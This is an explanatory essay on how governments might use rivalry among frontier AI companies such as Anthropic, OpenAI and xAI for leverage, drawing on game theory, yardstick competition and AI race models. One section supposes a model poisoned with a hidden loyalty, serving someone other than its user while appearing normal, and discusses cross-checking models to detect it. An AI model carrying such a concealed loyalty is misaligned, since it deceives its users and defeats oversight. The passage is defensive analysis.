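# Can governments control AI companies by keeping them rivals?

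## How a government can use rivalry among AI companies

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, which makes Gemini, and xAI, which makes Grok. These companies, or providers, sell access to their models to individuals, businesses and governments, and they compete for the same customers and engineers. A government that wants something from them can make its demand to all of them together, or it can deal with each one separately and leave it unsure what the others will do.

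The idea that a ruler gains by keeping others divided is old and has always had a mixed reputation. In an October 1787 letter to Thomas Jefferson, James Madison called *divide et impera* "the reprobated axiom of tyranny" but said in the same sentence that, with qualifications, it was the only policy for governing a republic justly. The idea became a practical question for AI in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over use limits, the contract terms in which a provider forbids certain uses of its model.

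### Buyer, rule-maker and enforcer

States meet the providers in three roles, usually through different offices.

An army or a tax office buys access to a model much as a bank does, and it can put pressure on suppliers in the same ways as other large customers. It can switch suppliers, divide a contract between two or more of them (a split award), or pay to keep a second source, which is another supplier able to deliver the same or an equivalent product. A government also has powers that a bank lacks. In the United States, an agency can use a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets it bar a supplier's products from its contracts.

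Legislatures and regulators make rules that apply to every provider, such as a duty to test models before release. A company facing a demand alone gives way because it fears losing out to competitors, but a general rule removes that fear by putting the same burden on all of them. Rivalry still helps rule-makers, because providers know far more about their models than officials do. When one provider shows that a safeguard works, officials can ask the others why they lack it. Economists call this yardstick competition, which means judging or paying one firm by the results of comparable firms. Officials lose this basis for comparison when providers all give them the same answers.

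Finally, competition law forbids rivals to fix prices and to make many other agreements that would weaken competition. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it, so their officials have a say in how far providers may discuss their terms of sale with each other. The government can also grant an antitrust waiver, which lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Private customers have no such power over whether their suppliers can act together.

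A government's offices have different aims. A defence ministry wants a working model by a certain date, an antitrust lawyer wants a case that will stand up in court, and legislators disagree among themselves. The arguments below treat "the government" as one player to keep the analysis manageable, but in a real dispute one office may well undo what another is trying to achieve. Still, a company negotiating with one office knows that the others exist.

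### Competition and deliberate division

Most rivalry among providers arises without any help from governments. If Google cuts a price because OpenAI might otherwise win the customer, a ministry that takes the better offer is only benefiting from competition. Divide and rule is a deliberate effort by a third party to stop others from acting together, through rewards, threats or control of what they know. For example, an official divides three bidders if he tells each in confidence that the other two have already dropped their objections, whether or not that is true. A rough test is whether the companies would have stood together if the government had not acted as it did.

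Competition law is hard to place on either side of this distinction. A ban on price-fixing is a deliberate effort to stop sellers from acting together, enforced with fines and sometimes prison, and few people object to it because buyers would pay higher prices if sellers colluded. Keeping companies divided can therefore serve the public, and any objection to it in a particular case has to rest on what the companies would have done together.

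How well rivalry works depends on what the government wants. If it wants a better price or product, rivalry works well, because anyone can compare prices, quality shows up in use, and a company would usually rather cut its margin than lose the sale. The government may instead want its own terms of use. The Pentagon, for example, demanded that models be usable for "all lawful purposes", meaning anything the law allows, with no further use limits. A company that agrees gives up a restriction but little or no money, so pressure can work fast. Whether the public gains depends on the restriction and on how far one trusts the government.

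Safer conduct is the hardest of the three to get through rivalry. More testing, slower releases and better security take money and time, outsiders find them difficult to measure, and a company that spends heavily on them may lose business to one that does not. A buyer can still make companies compete on safety if it can tell which is safer and will pay more for it. But the contract clause that a government wants removed may itself be a safeguard, and if the government uses competition among providers to remove it, the government gets the terms it wants but makes conduct less safe.

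### The account by Posner, Spier and Vermeule

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) examines how a third party keeps others apart. It begins from the complaint that people invoke the maxim often and loosely. A blog post presenting the paper, *Divide and conquer!*, cites examples from a few weeks of news stories, in which President Obama was dividing American Jews, Chrysler and GM were dividing car dealers, and interior designers were dividing small rooms to make them look bigger. The paper treats the phrase as a placeholder for a family of related ideas and uses two games to sort their different mechanisms.

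The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave at any time and catch a hare alone, which is worth less than half a stag but is certain. Each hunter prefers the stag as long as he expects the other to stay, so cooperation is stable unless one comes to doubt the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal pays whatever the other player does. Two players who meet once will betray each other, although both would do better by cooperating. Repetition can change this, because a player who betrays today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. It does so only if the players do not know which round is the last. In a known last round there is no tomorrow and both betray; in the round before it, then, neither has any cooperation left to protect, and the reasoning runs back to the start. This is why Posner and his co-authors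 use an indefinitely repeated version. (A contract with a fixed end and no prospect of renewal is, on this logic, a bad place to look for solidarity.)

Posner and colleagues add to both games a third party who does not play but will suffer if the players cooperate. In their 2009 working paper, this party can prevent cooperation by sabotaging the players' communication channels, bribing them or penalising them. They apply the scheme to labour law, constitutional design, imperialism, international law, litigation and antitrust, among other fields, and discuss when division reduces social welfare and when it increases it. These uses are too varied for a single moral judgment. An employer who buys off half a workforce and a prosecutor who offers leniency to the first cartel member to confess are using closely related methods.

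Litigation offers the clearest parallel to a state's bargaining with its suppliers. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (2008), by Spier and Yeon-Koo Che, models a single defendant facing several plaintiffs, with a fixed cost of going to court. The plaintiffs can afford to sue if they share that cost, but a plaintiff left alone cannot. The defendant therefore makes each a separate take-it-or-leave-it offer, and because each fears being the one left over, they settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem gets worse with more plaintiffs, and worse again if the defendant approaches them one after another. The effects on everyone else are mixed, since more cases settle and less money goes on lawyers, but the defendant has less reason to behave well. The remedies that Spier and Che consider include voting rules, payments among the plaintiffs and covenants not to accept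 discriminatory offers. Plaintiffs can sign such a covenant, but competing companies that sign one about their terms of sale may face antitrust action.

### A worked example

Suppose a government asks two AI providers, A and B, to drop their use limits. Each can keep its limits or accept the government's terms. The payoffs here are invented and stand for everything a company cares about in this decision, including revenue and reputation. If both keep their limits, the government buys from both with the limits in place because it needs a model, and each gets 60. If both accept, they share the business on the government's terms and each gets 50. If only one accepts, it takes all the business and gets 100, and the other gets 0.

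| | B holds | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A accepts | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If B holds, A gets 100 by accepting and 60 by holding. If B accepts, A gets 50 by accepting and nothing by holding. Accepting is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, and both companies accept without further effort from the government. They get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding. In a single round this is ordinary competition, and it leads companies to accept the government's terms as readily as it would lead them to lower their prices.

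Now let the same choice come round again without end, and let both companies follow a severe rule: each holds as long as the other has held, and after any break both accept for ever. A company that keeps to this gets 60 in every round. A company that breaks gets 100 once and 50 in every round afterwards. The comparison turns on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff a round from now. Holding is worth 60/(1 − δ). Breaking is worth 100 + 50δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and holding is at least as good when

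60 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 50δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.8.

δ can be read as a measure of patience or as the chance that the dealings continue for another round, in which case 0.8 means an average of five rounds. A company that expects the market to look entirely different in two contract cycles will have a δ below 0.8. A high δ makes holding out possible but does not guarantee it, because both companies accepting in every round is also a stable outcome, however patient they are.

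Each tactic in the Posner catalogue changes this threshold differently. If the government adds a one-off bonus of 20 for the company that breaks ranks, holding requires a discount factor of about 0.86. Secrecy raises the threshold more than this bonus does. If the government can keep a deal quiet for one extra round, the other company goes on holding while it loses the business. The company that broke ranks then gets 100 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.8, or δ of about 0.89. Each further round of concealment raises the threshold again. A buyer might therefore want confidential contract terms even when it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

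Penalties are less straightforward because their effect depends on which companies bear them. A fine or ban on a lone refuser leaves the threshold at 0.8, because the threshold depends on what a breaker gains and loses, and the breaker never bears the penalty. If the government instead penalizes both companies by 10 each when both refuse, refusing together brings 50, no more than accepting together, so even a perfectly patient company gains nothing by it. But the threat to punish both suppliers isn't credible unless the government has a third supplier or is willing to go without.

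### Doubt, threats and talk

The payoffs above leave out any harm that accepting does to a company's reputation. Suppose customers and staff resent a company that accepts alone, and the harm to its reputation lowers its payoff by 50. A company that accepts alone now gets 50 instead of 100, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

| | B holds | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 60, 60 | 0, 50 |
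| A accepts | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

A does best to hold if it is sure that B will hold, and to accept if it is sure that B will accept. Holding doesn't require repeated dealings or the threat of retaliation. When A is unsure, let p be the probability it gives to B's holding. Accepting brings A 50 whatever B does, and holding brings 60p on average, so holding is better only if p is above 5/6, about 83 per cent. Both companies prefer the outcome in which both hold, and neither has any reason to cheat the other, but A will still accept if it sees a one-in-five chance that B will.

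The government can also threaten a blacklist, so that a company that refuses alone loses other business worth 50 and ends with −50. If p is the probability that B also refuses, refusing now brings A 60p − 50(1 − p). That is at least as good as accepting, which brings 50, only when p is at least 10/11, about 91 per cent. With a penalty of 200, p must be at least 96 per cent. The threat works only if A has some doubt that B will refuse, because if A is certain, no penalty on a lone refuser can change its decision. The threat costs the government little when it works, because both companies accept and there is nobody to punish.

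Promises can be just as cheap for the government. If it offers 11 to a company that accepts alone, that company would get 61, compared with 60 if both refuse. Accepting is again each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both accept. Since neither accepted alone, the government doesn't have to pay the 11.

Secrecy can work without changing the payoffs. Suppose A is 90 per cent confident that B will hold, which is enough without the blacklist but slightly too little with it. If an official hints to A that B "is being reasonable", A's confidence may fall to 80 per cent, and A then gives in with or without the blacklist. A can check the hint only by asking B. Having more competitors also raises the confidence A needs in each one. If A faces four, decides independently of them and gains from holding only if all four hold, it has to be about 96 per cent sure of each to reach the 5/6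 it needs for all of them, even with no blacklist.

A and B could undo most of this by talking to each other. In the stag hunt, each can believe what the other says, because a company that plans to accept gets 50 whatever the other does and has no reason to lie. In the prisoner's dilemma, A wants B to hold out while A signs, so A's assurances mean little, and B needs to see what A has signed in time to respond. In both games, a government that wants the use limits gone benefits from keeping each company from learning the other's plans and contracts. Employees of competing AI companies seem to have understood this in 2026, when they signed a joint open letter. Executives have less freedom to do the same, because the government negotiating with them also enforces the law on what competitors may discuss.

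This does not always hold in theory. Kapon models an authority that wants members of a group to inform on one another, and finds conditions under which the authority does equally well whether or not the members can communicate. Kapon also identifies a class of simple information arrangements that are reliably better for the authority than public communication, and suggests that groups whose members gain unequally from misbehaviour are easier to turn against one another. Applying a model of whistleblowing to the procurement of AI is a stretch, but it would imply that a coalition of one large government contractor and several companies with little government business starts out weak.

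Talk among suppliers can also hurt an honest buyer. Barron and Guo's *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* studies a principal who deals with a series of agents, each for a short time, while the agents talk to each other. Talk keeps the principal honest, because all the agents can punish a cheat together. It also lets an agent do shoddy work and then demand payment by threatening to tell the others that the principal cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation, although investigating the agents' work can restore some of it. A government could fairly argue that suppliers who talk to each other would make it keep its promises but might also extort it.

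### When the government starts with one company

In the worked example, both companies face the demand at once, but governments often begin with one company. The others then have to guess whether the dispute concerns them. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) presents a theory of divide and conquer based on that guess. Its examples are political, including the Munich Agreement of 1938 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

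An attacker privately knows what it would gain from each of two victims, but everyone knows that it would gain at least as much from one, the target, as from the other, the bystander. Each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by c. A victim does worse by fighting alone than by surrendering, but both victims do better by fighting together than by surrendering. The bystander sees whether the target resists before she decides whether to join. If she knew that she was next, she would join, and the target, expecting this, would fight. The victims therefore can't fail to unite just because they doubt each other, as players in a stag hunt can. They can fail only because the bystander is unsure whether the attacker will attack her too.

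The bystander stays out if the probability that she is next, given that the attacker found the target worth attacking, is no higher than a threshold κ, which is her expected loss from joining the fight as a share of her loss if she is conquered. Suppose the attacker's gains run from 0 to 1 and all combinations consistent with the order of the victims are equally likely. The probability that she is next is then (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the cost of an attack. Suppose also that κ is 0.5, so she expects to lose half as much by joining as she would if conquered. If an attack costs 0.2, the probability is two thirds, she joins, and division fails. If an attack costs 0.5, the probability is one third. She can then reasonably stay out, in which case the target surrenders and the attacker comes for her next one time in three. Joint resistance is also possible at that higher cost, and the outcome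 depends on what everyone expects. Che and colleagues also find a mixed equilibrium in such cases, in which an attacker that counts on acquiescence sometimes meets joint resistance.

A more extreme attack on one AI company can make it easier for a government to divide the rest from it. People look for an explanation when a government does something extreme, and the easiest one is that the target was a special case. If a government uses a measure against one provider that most people thought was out of bounds, the other providers may conclude that the quarrel is personal, whereas bullying suppliers every month would frighten all of them.

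Statements and treaties can both affect whether bystanders expect to be attacked next. An attacker benefits from presenting its first attack as exceptional, while an early victim benefits from presenting it as part of a wider campaign. Collective defence commitments make it harder for bystanders to stand aside, whereas neutrality or non-aggression agreements may reassure them and leave the target exposed. A side agreement that a government signs with one AI provider while fighting another looks much like a neutrality or non-aggression agreement.

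In this theory, a bystander gains nothing when the target falls, but a rival AI company may gain the target's contracts. It is therefore more tempted to stay out than the bystander in the theory. A company could be quite sure that its own turn will come and still take the money in the meantime, as the lone accepter does in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three views

People who want governments to control the providers draw different lessons from this. Some argue that rivalry gives the state leverage, because a government with several capable suppliers can compare them, use them to check each other, and replace any of them. Others argue that rivalry pushes companies to drop safeguards that each would keep if it could count on the others to do the same, so the state should let them cooperate on safety under its supervision. A third group would rely on binding rules for all providers and on the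 state having enough expertise and computing power of its own that its safety does not depend on a deal with any company. The three groups disagree about whether a government can replace a provider when it has to, what the rivals compete to offer, and whether the rivals stay divided once the government puts pressure on one of them.

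## The case for rivalry: substitutes, comparison and mutual checks

People who think rivalry gives governments control usually start with purchasing, because a buyer with a good alternative can reject a supplier's terms.

### Turning down a supplier's terms

The Pentagon has made the purchasing argument most often, usually through Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the US military could use on classified systems. After American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro that January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a military software contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a threat to its access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael worried a guardrail in the software might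 trip during the next fight, and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to give the military false answers.

Michael's remedy was to buy from all the providers on identical terms. By May the department had agreements with eight companies, all allowing any lawful use, and he promised that it would never again rely on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He has another reason for using several suppliers, which would hold even if none of them ever refused anything. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports his view that the lead in AI changes hands every month or even every week, so a military with only one model may fall behind.

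Michael also objected on principle, calling it undemocratic for Anthropic to demand stricter limits on military use than law and regulation already imposed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the managers of an AI company. On this view, a sole supplier that forbids a lawful use is making military policy without a mandate. A second supplier solves this problem without coercion, because the first can keep its principles and lose the contract.

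The weak point in Michael's argument is the word "lawful". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that the only American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time. A company that drops its own limit on such weapons is therefore deferring to the Pentagon much more than to Congress. This doesn't make the company the right body to decide, but "all lawful purposes" gives elected legislators less say than the argument suggests.

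Whether the Pentagon can switch suppliers depends on how similar the models are. In March 2026 Michael said that work done with the different frontier models looked very similar, that he expected little disruption, and that the models might converge. Outside government, *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, by security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, takes a similar view. It treats the best models as close to commodities, because the leading companies overtake each other by small steps every few months and users prefer the top model to the second, third or tenth best only about six times in ten. Even if every large company refused to sell, the Pentagon could still use the dozens of open-weight models it has already deployed, which have public parameters and can be run without the developer's help.

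Schneier and Sanders thought the split was probably the best outcome for both sides, and objected only to the government's threats. If the substitutes are as good as they say, the threats are hard to explain as a way of getting a working model, because the department could have bought one from another company. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) suggests another explanation, reporting that one official acknowledged in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three companies. Using a dispute with one company to influence talks with its rivals goes beyond switching suppliers and resembles divide and rule.

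A ready substitute limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to a department and the next-best model, at the same price, is worth 90, but switching costs 30. Losing Claude would leave the department with 60, so Anthropic could demand up to 40 more, in money or restrictions, before the department would do better to leave. If the other model were already installed, Anthropic could demand only up to 10 more. Suppose keeping that model on standby costs 20. This is worthwhile only if the department thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that Anthropic would otherwise demand the full 40.

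The finding that users prefer the top model six times in ten is relevant to the gap between 100 and 90, but not to the 30, which may be the larger number for a military. Michael himself said that he couldn't just switch on a few other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, technicians have to remove each integration piece by piece, and the replacement must pass strict security reviews before it touches a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office can take months at the Pentagon. Operators also learn how a particular model fails, and have to start again with a new one.

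Supporters of rivalry answer that the department should pay these costs before a dispute, when nobody can exploit them. The Pentagon seems to be trying to do this. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told reporters that defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services connect easily with others, because the department might have to go "all in" on a different model six months later. Roslyn Layton, a technology-policy researcher, argued in a commentary for Federal News Network that being able to swap vendors gives the Pentagon negotiating power it has not consistently had in decades, though she accepts that a system with many suppliers is harder to integrate and coordinate.

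Layton's description of the eight new suppliers shows that they are not all substitutes for one another. She expects connectivity from SpaceX, frontier models from OpenAI and Google, chips from Nvidia, open-weight models from Reflection, and large-scale deployment from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. If OpenAI walked away, Nvidia could not replace it. The military also uses Grok, so the Pentagon has perhaps three frontier-model providers that could replace one another, which is still far better than one.

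Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on a particular task. In spring 2026 Anthropic produced Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. The government drafted policies that would let agencies use it while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. When only one model can do a job, a department that needs the job done has no substitute, however many contracts it has signed.

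The alternatives also have to differ on the point in dispute. By February one company, reportedly xAI, had told the Pentagon that it accepted all lawful use at any level of classification. If every frontier provider had insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits or make do with open-weight models.

### Learning from comparisons

A regulator who sets a monopoly's prices knows what the firm spends but not what it would spend if it tried harder. If the regulator covers whatever the firm spends, the firm has little reason to cut its costs. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price a firm receives on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, even if the firms don't compete for the same customers.

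In an invented example, three water companies, A, B and C, serve three similar towns, and each supplies 100 units a year. A unit costs 10 to supply. A company that spends 200 a year on better management can cut that to 6, which saves 400. The regulator pays every company a fixed 200 for overheads and a price for each unit.

If the price equals the company's own cost, a company that improves receives 600 plus 200 and spends 600 plus 200, so it earns nothing. A company that doesn't improve receives 1,200, spends 1,000 and keeps 200. So no company improves, and each town pays 1,200.

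Now let A's price be the average of the unit costs of B and C, and set the prices of B and C in the same way. A's profit is then:

| | B and C improve | B and C do not |
|---|---|---|
| A improves | 0 | 400 |
| A does not | −200 | 200 |

A is 200 better off if it improves, whatever the others do, because its own savings no longer lower its price. The same is true of the other two companies, so all three improve and each town pays 800. The regulator did not have to find out how water companies could save money. In Shleifer's more general model, each firm also chooses the socially efficient level of cost reduction. He noted that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way, at a rate for each group of diagnoses instead of refunding whatever the hospital had spent.

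The scheme goes wrong if the firms are less alike than the regulator believes. Suppose that C's town is on a hill and each unit costs 3 more to pump there. When all three improve, C has a unit cost of 9 and a price of 6, and loses 300 through no fault of its own. A and B receive 7.5 a unit and earn 150 each. If the regulator knows about the hill, it can fix this by adding 3 to C's price and leaving the pumping cost out of the others' average. Shleifer shows that the mechanism extends to observable differences. But if the regulator can't tell which towns are hilly, every company will claim that its town is. Planned economies faced a version of this problem. China has ranked its provinces against one another on growth and output, since one province does roughly the same job as another, but it is much harder to judge a steel ministry by the results of a mining ministry.

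The table also shows why the companies would want to agree not to improve. If none of them improves, each keeps 200 a year, and if all of them do, each keeps nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the earlier worked example, except that here the public gains when cooperation fails. A company that breaks the agreement gets 400 once and nothing afterwards, so the agreement can hold whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5, a condition that companies expecting to deal with the same regulator for decades should easily meet. Shleifer's result therefore depends on competition law or mistrust to stop the firms from agreeing to stay idle. A regulator can also use comparisons from abroad, since a foreign firm is less likely to be party to the agreement.

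Comparison also causes problems when a firm can save money in ways the regulator does not measure. Suppose C skips its water-quality tests, which lowers its unit cost to 5 and earns it a profit of 100. The price for A and B falls to 5.5, so each loses 50 if it continues to test and is under pressure to stop.

That matters for AI because the qualities that are easiest to compare are not the ones people worry about most. Soldiers can tell which model is faster. Michael said that users of Maven, the military's Palantir system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He has an interest in saying so, but other users could check the claim. Security and honest testing are harder to rank. A provider that reports few dangerous incidents may be careful, or it may not be looking for them. For yardstick competition to improve safety, officials would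 need measurements that don't improve when a provider looks less hard for problems, such as results from outsiders running the same tests on every model.

### Regulating part of an industry

Governments usually think of regulating a whole industry or leaving it alone. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, suggested something in between. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that in some industries a government does better to regulate one firm, or a few, and leave the others free. A single firm that behaves competitively can change the conduct of all the others, since they have to match what it offers. Ayres and Braithwaite find support in the behaviour of large private buyers, who sometimes pay to keep a second supplier alive. Ordinary consumers are too scattered to do this for themselves, so the state can do it for them. (Governments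 have also paid for second sources on their own account, in jet engines for example.)

Regulating only part of an industry is attractive because each part limits what can go wrong in the other. If the unregulated firms agree to raise prices, customers can go to the regulated firm, whose price the government holds down. If the regulator makes a foolish rule, or comes to serve the companies it oversees, customers can go to the unregulated firms, which don't have to follow the rule. Ayres and Braithwaite call this a system of "checks and balances". It also produces evidence about the rules. Suppose a government required two of four AI providers to undergo outside security audits before each release. If those two went on releasing good models at the usual pace, the other two could hardly claim that audits would ruin them. If the audited companies fell far behind and had no fewer security failures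 than the others, officials would have reason to reconsider the requirement.

For safety, though, partial regulation can backfire. Partial regulation of prices works because customers will move to get lower prices. Customers of an AI company may not care about an audit, particularly if the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall on someone else. They would then move to the unaudited companies, which may be cheaper and quicker, and the rule would shift business towards the riskier firms. A single serious accident at an unregulated provider can also do harm that no amount of care by its competitors can undo.

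The government can fix some of these problems by buying only from the audited companies, which compensates them for the burden of being audited, or by starting with the companies whose models could do the most damage. Ayres and Braithwaite do not recommend partial regulation everywhere, because they think the right approach depends on the structure of the industry and on how well its firms govern themselves. Partial regulation suits AI best where customers notice the benefit of a rule, as with prices or reliability. For dangers to the public, it is more useful as a trial, in which officials test a rule on a few companies before applying it to all of them.

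### Suppliers that check one another

Michael's fear of a poisoned model suggests another reason to have several suppliers. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could use training to give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it serves someone other than its user while appearing to work normally. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse improper orders, as several South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought worries that personally loyal AI systems in their place would not. One corrupted model could also run in thousands of places at once, without the many recruits that a conspiracy among soldiers would need.

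An army with one supplier has little to compare a suspect model with. With several suppliers, it can give the same task to two models and investigate when they disagree, or ask one company's model to inspect code written by another's. A plotter would then need to corrupt more than one company. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to look for each other's faults.

Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier, the army faces a 5 per cent risk. If it gives the same decision to three models and acts only when at least two agree, a plotter must compromise two of the three, and the chance of that is about 0.7 per cent. But if it uses four models for four separate jobs, no model checks another, and the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 18.5 per cent, although each controls only part of the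 work. The Pentagon's plans look closer to separate jobs. Waldron expects different models for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and choosing targets.

Mutual checks also assume that the models are independent, which is hard to achieve. AI companies hire from the same small pool of engineers, use the same few kinds of chip, and train on much of the same public text. Something that corrupts one model, such as a poisoned data set, could therefore corrupt several. The purchasing argument works best when the models are nearly identical, so that one can replace another, but the more alike they are, the worse they are at catching each other's errors. A government that wanted both benefits would have to ask for models that do the same work but are built as differently as possible.

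The two purposes also conflict in operations. Michael wants several models so that a refusal by one will not stop a mission, but a check is only useful if a disagreement can stop something. A commander who responds to every refusal by switching to the next model makes the mission more reliable by ignoring a possible warning. One option would be to let the mission continue but send a record of the disagreement to someone outside the chain of command. This fits Forethought's proposals that the government log its use of AI comprehensively and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies.

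Rivalry among suppliers helps protect the government from them, but it does much less to protect the public from the government. Forethought thinks companies are badly placed to police how officials use their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. It also warns that even a perfectly obedient AI would be catastrophic if it served someone staging a coup. If four suppliers have all accepted the same terms, a leader with unlawful plans has four obedient systems to choose from. Mutual checks would help in that case only if at least some of the models refused and someone able to act on the refusal heard about it.

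### Rivalry among the armed services

In a related argument from 1961, the political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested that competition among the American armed services had strengthened civilian control since the Second World War. The usual view was that this competition wasted money and weakened central control, and that the services should be unified further, perhaps even in a single uniform. Between the wars, each service had typically faced civilian opponents largely alone. The Navy and the shipbuilders fought supporters of disarmament in both parties, and the Army quarrelled with schools, churches and unions over officer training in universities. After 1945 the services spent much more of their effort fighting one another, which let civilian leaders act as judges between them.

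He was drawing on one country over about fifteen years, when the budget, the weapons and the enemy also changed, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from rivalry. People also disagreed at the time about what civilian control meant. Lyons (1961), in *The New Civil-Military Relations*, published in the same journal issue, held that the concept had little significance for the security problems the United States then faced. His doubt also applies to AI, because an official who picks one of four models is formally in charge but has little control over the result if he can't judge what any of them is doing. The services' quarrels helped civilians who could follow the arguments, and a government would need its own technical staff to get the same help from quarrels between AI companies.

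The comparison also fails because an AI company, unlike the Army, can leave the government and find other customers, and competition for those customers may reward it for saying no to the government. Schneier and Sanders think that Anthropic's public stand against the Pentagon was quite possibly worth more to it than the contracts it lost, because consumers and businesses value a supplier that looks trustworthy. They suspect that OpenAI, which took the work, may have walked into a trap. To the extent they are right, a government that relies on rivalry has to offer companies more than they could gain from others by refusing it.

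## The case for supervised cooperation among the companies

People who want governments to let AI companies cooperate expect competition to make the companies hurry. A government with many suppliers to choose from can threaten to drop a company that tests too little, but it may still not get more testing, because the other suppliers are under the same pressure to release quickly. On this view, officials would gain more control by helping the companies agree on safety and then holding them to the agreement.

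### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the argument into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds with probability 0.7 and ends in disaster with probability 0.3.

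Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill a team can have, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is 1, the gap between the most and least skilled possible teams is as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, recklessness can rarely make up for a lack of skill.

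Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se, and the cut gains it εse/µ in all. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

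s = µ/(en),

and the teams choose full safety if µ is at least en.

In the model, µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, and e is the enmity between teams. When both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Two teams take no risks at all if µ is raised to 2, or if e is halved to 0.5.

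Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety most. If all the capabilities are public, the ablest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

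| Teams | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. This is a problem for a government that wants to use yardstick competition, at least if it publishes who is ahead. Publishing safety records might work differently, since the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions.

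In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own skill. With µ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is rarely weak. On the whole, though, the model supports the opposite conclusion to the purchasing argument. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage groups to merge. They say dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

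### One winner, and safety that always costs speed

In the model, whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. So far, several companies have sold frontier models at the same time, and one that falls behind loses only some of its customers, so cutting corners is less tempting. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams divide the benefit from each round of development in proportion to their speed. A careless team moves faster but may be found out, and then the careful team takes the whole benefit. Suppose the benefit is 100, precautions cost 10, and carelessness doubles a team's speed. Two careful teams earn 40 each. A careless team facing a careful one earns about 67 if nobody finds out, so a 40 per cent chance of discovery removes the gain, leaving aside any prize for finishing the race first.

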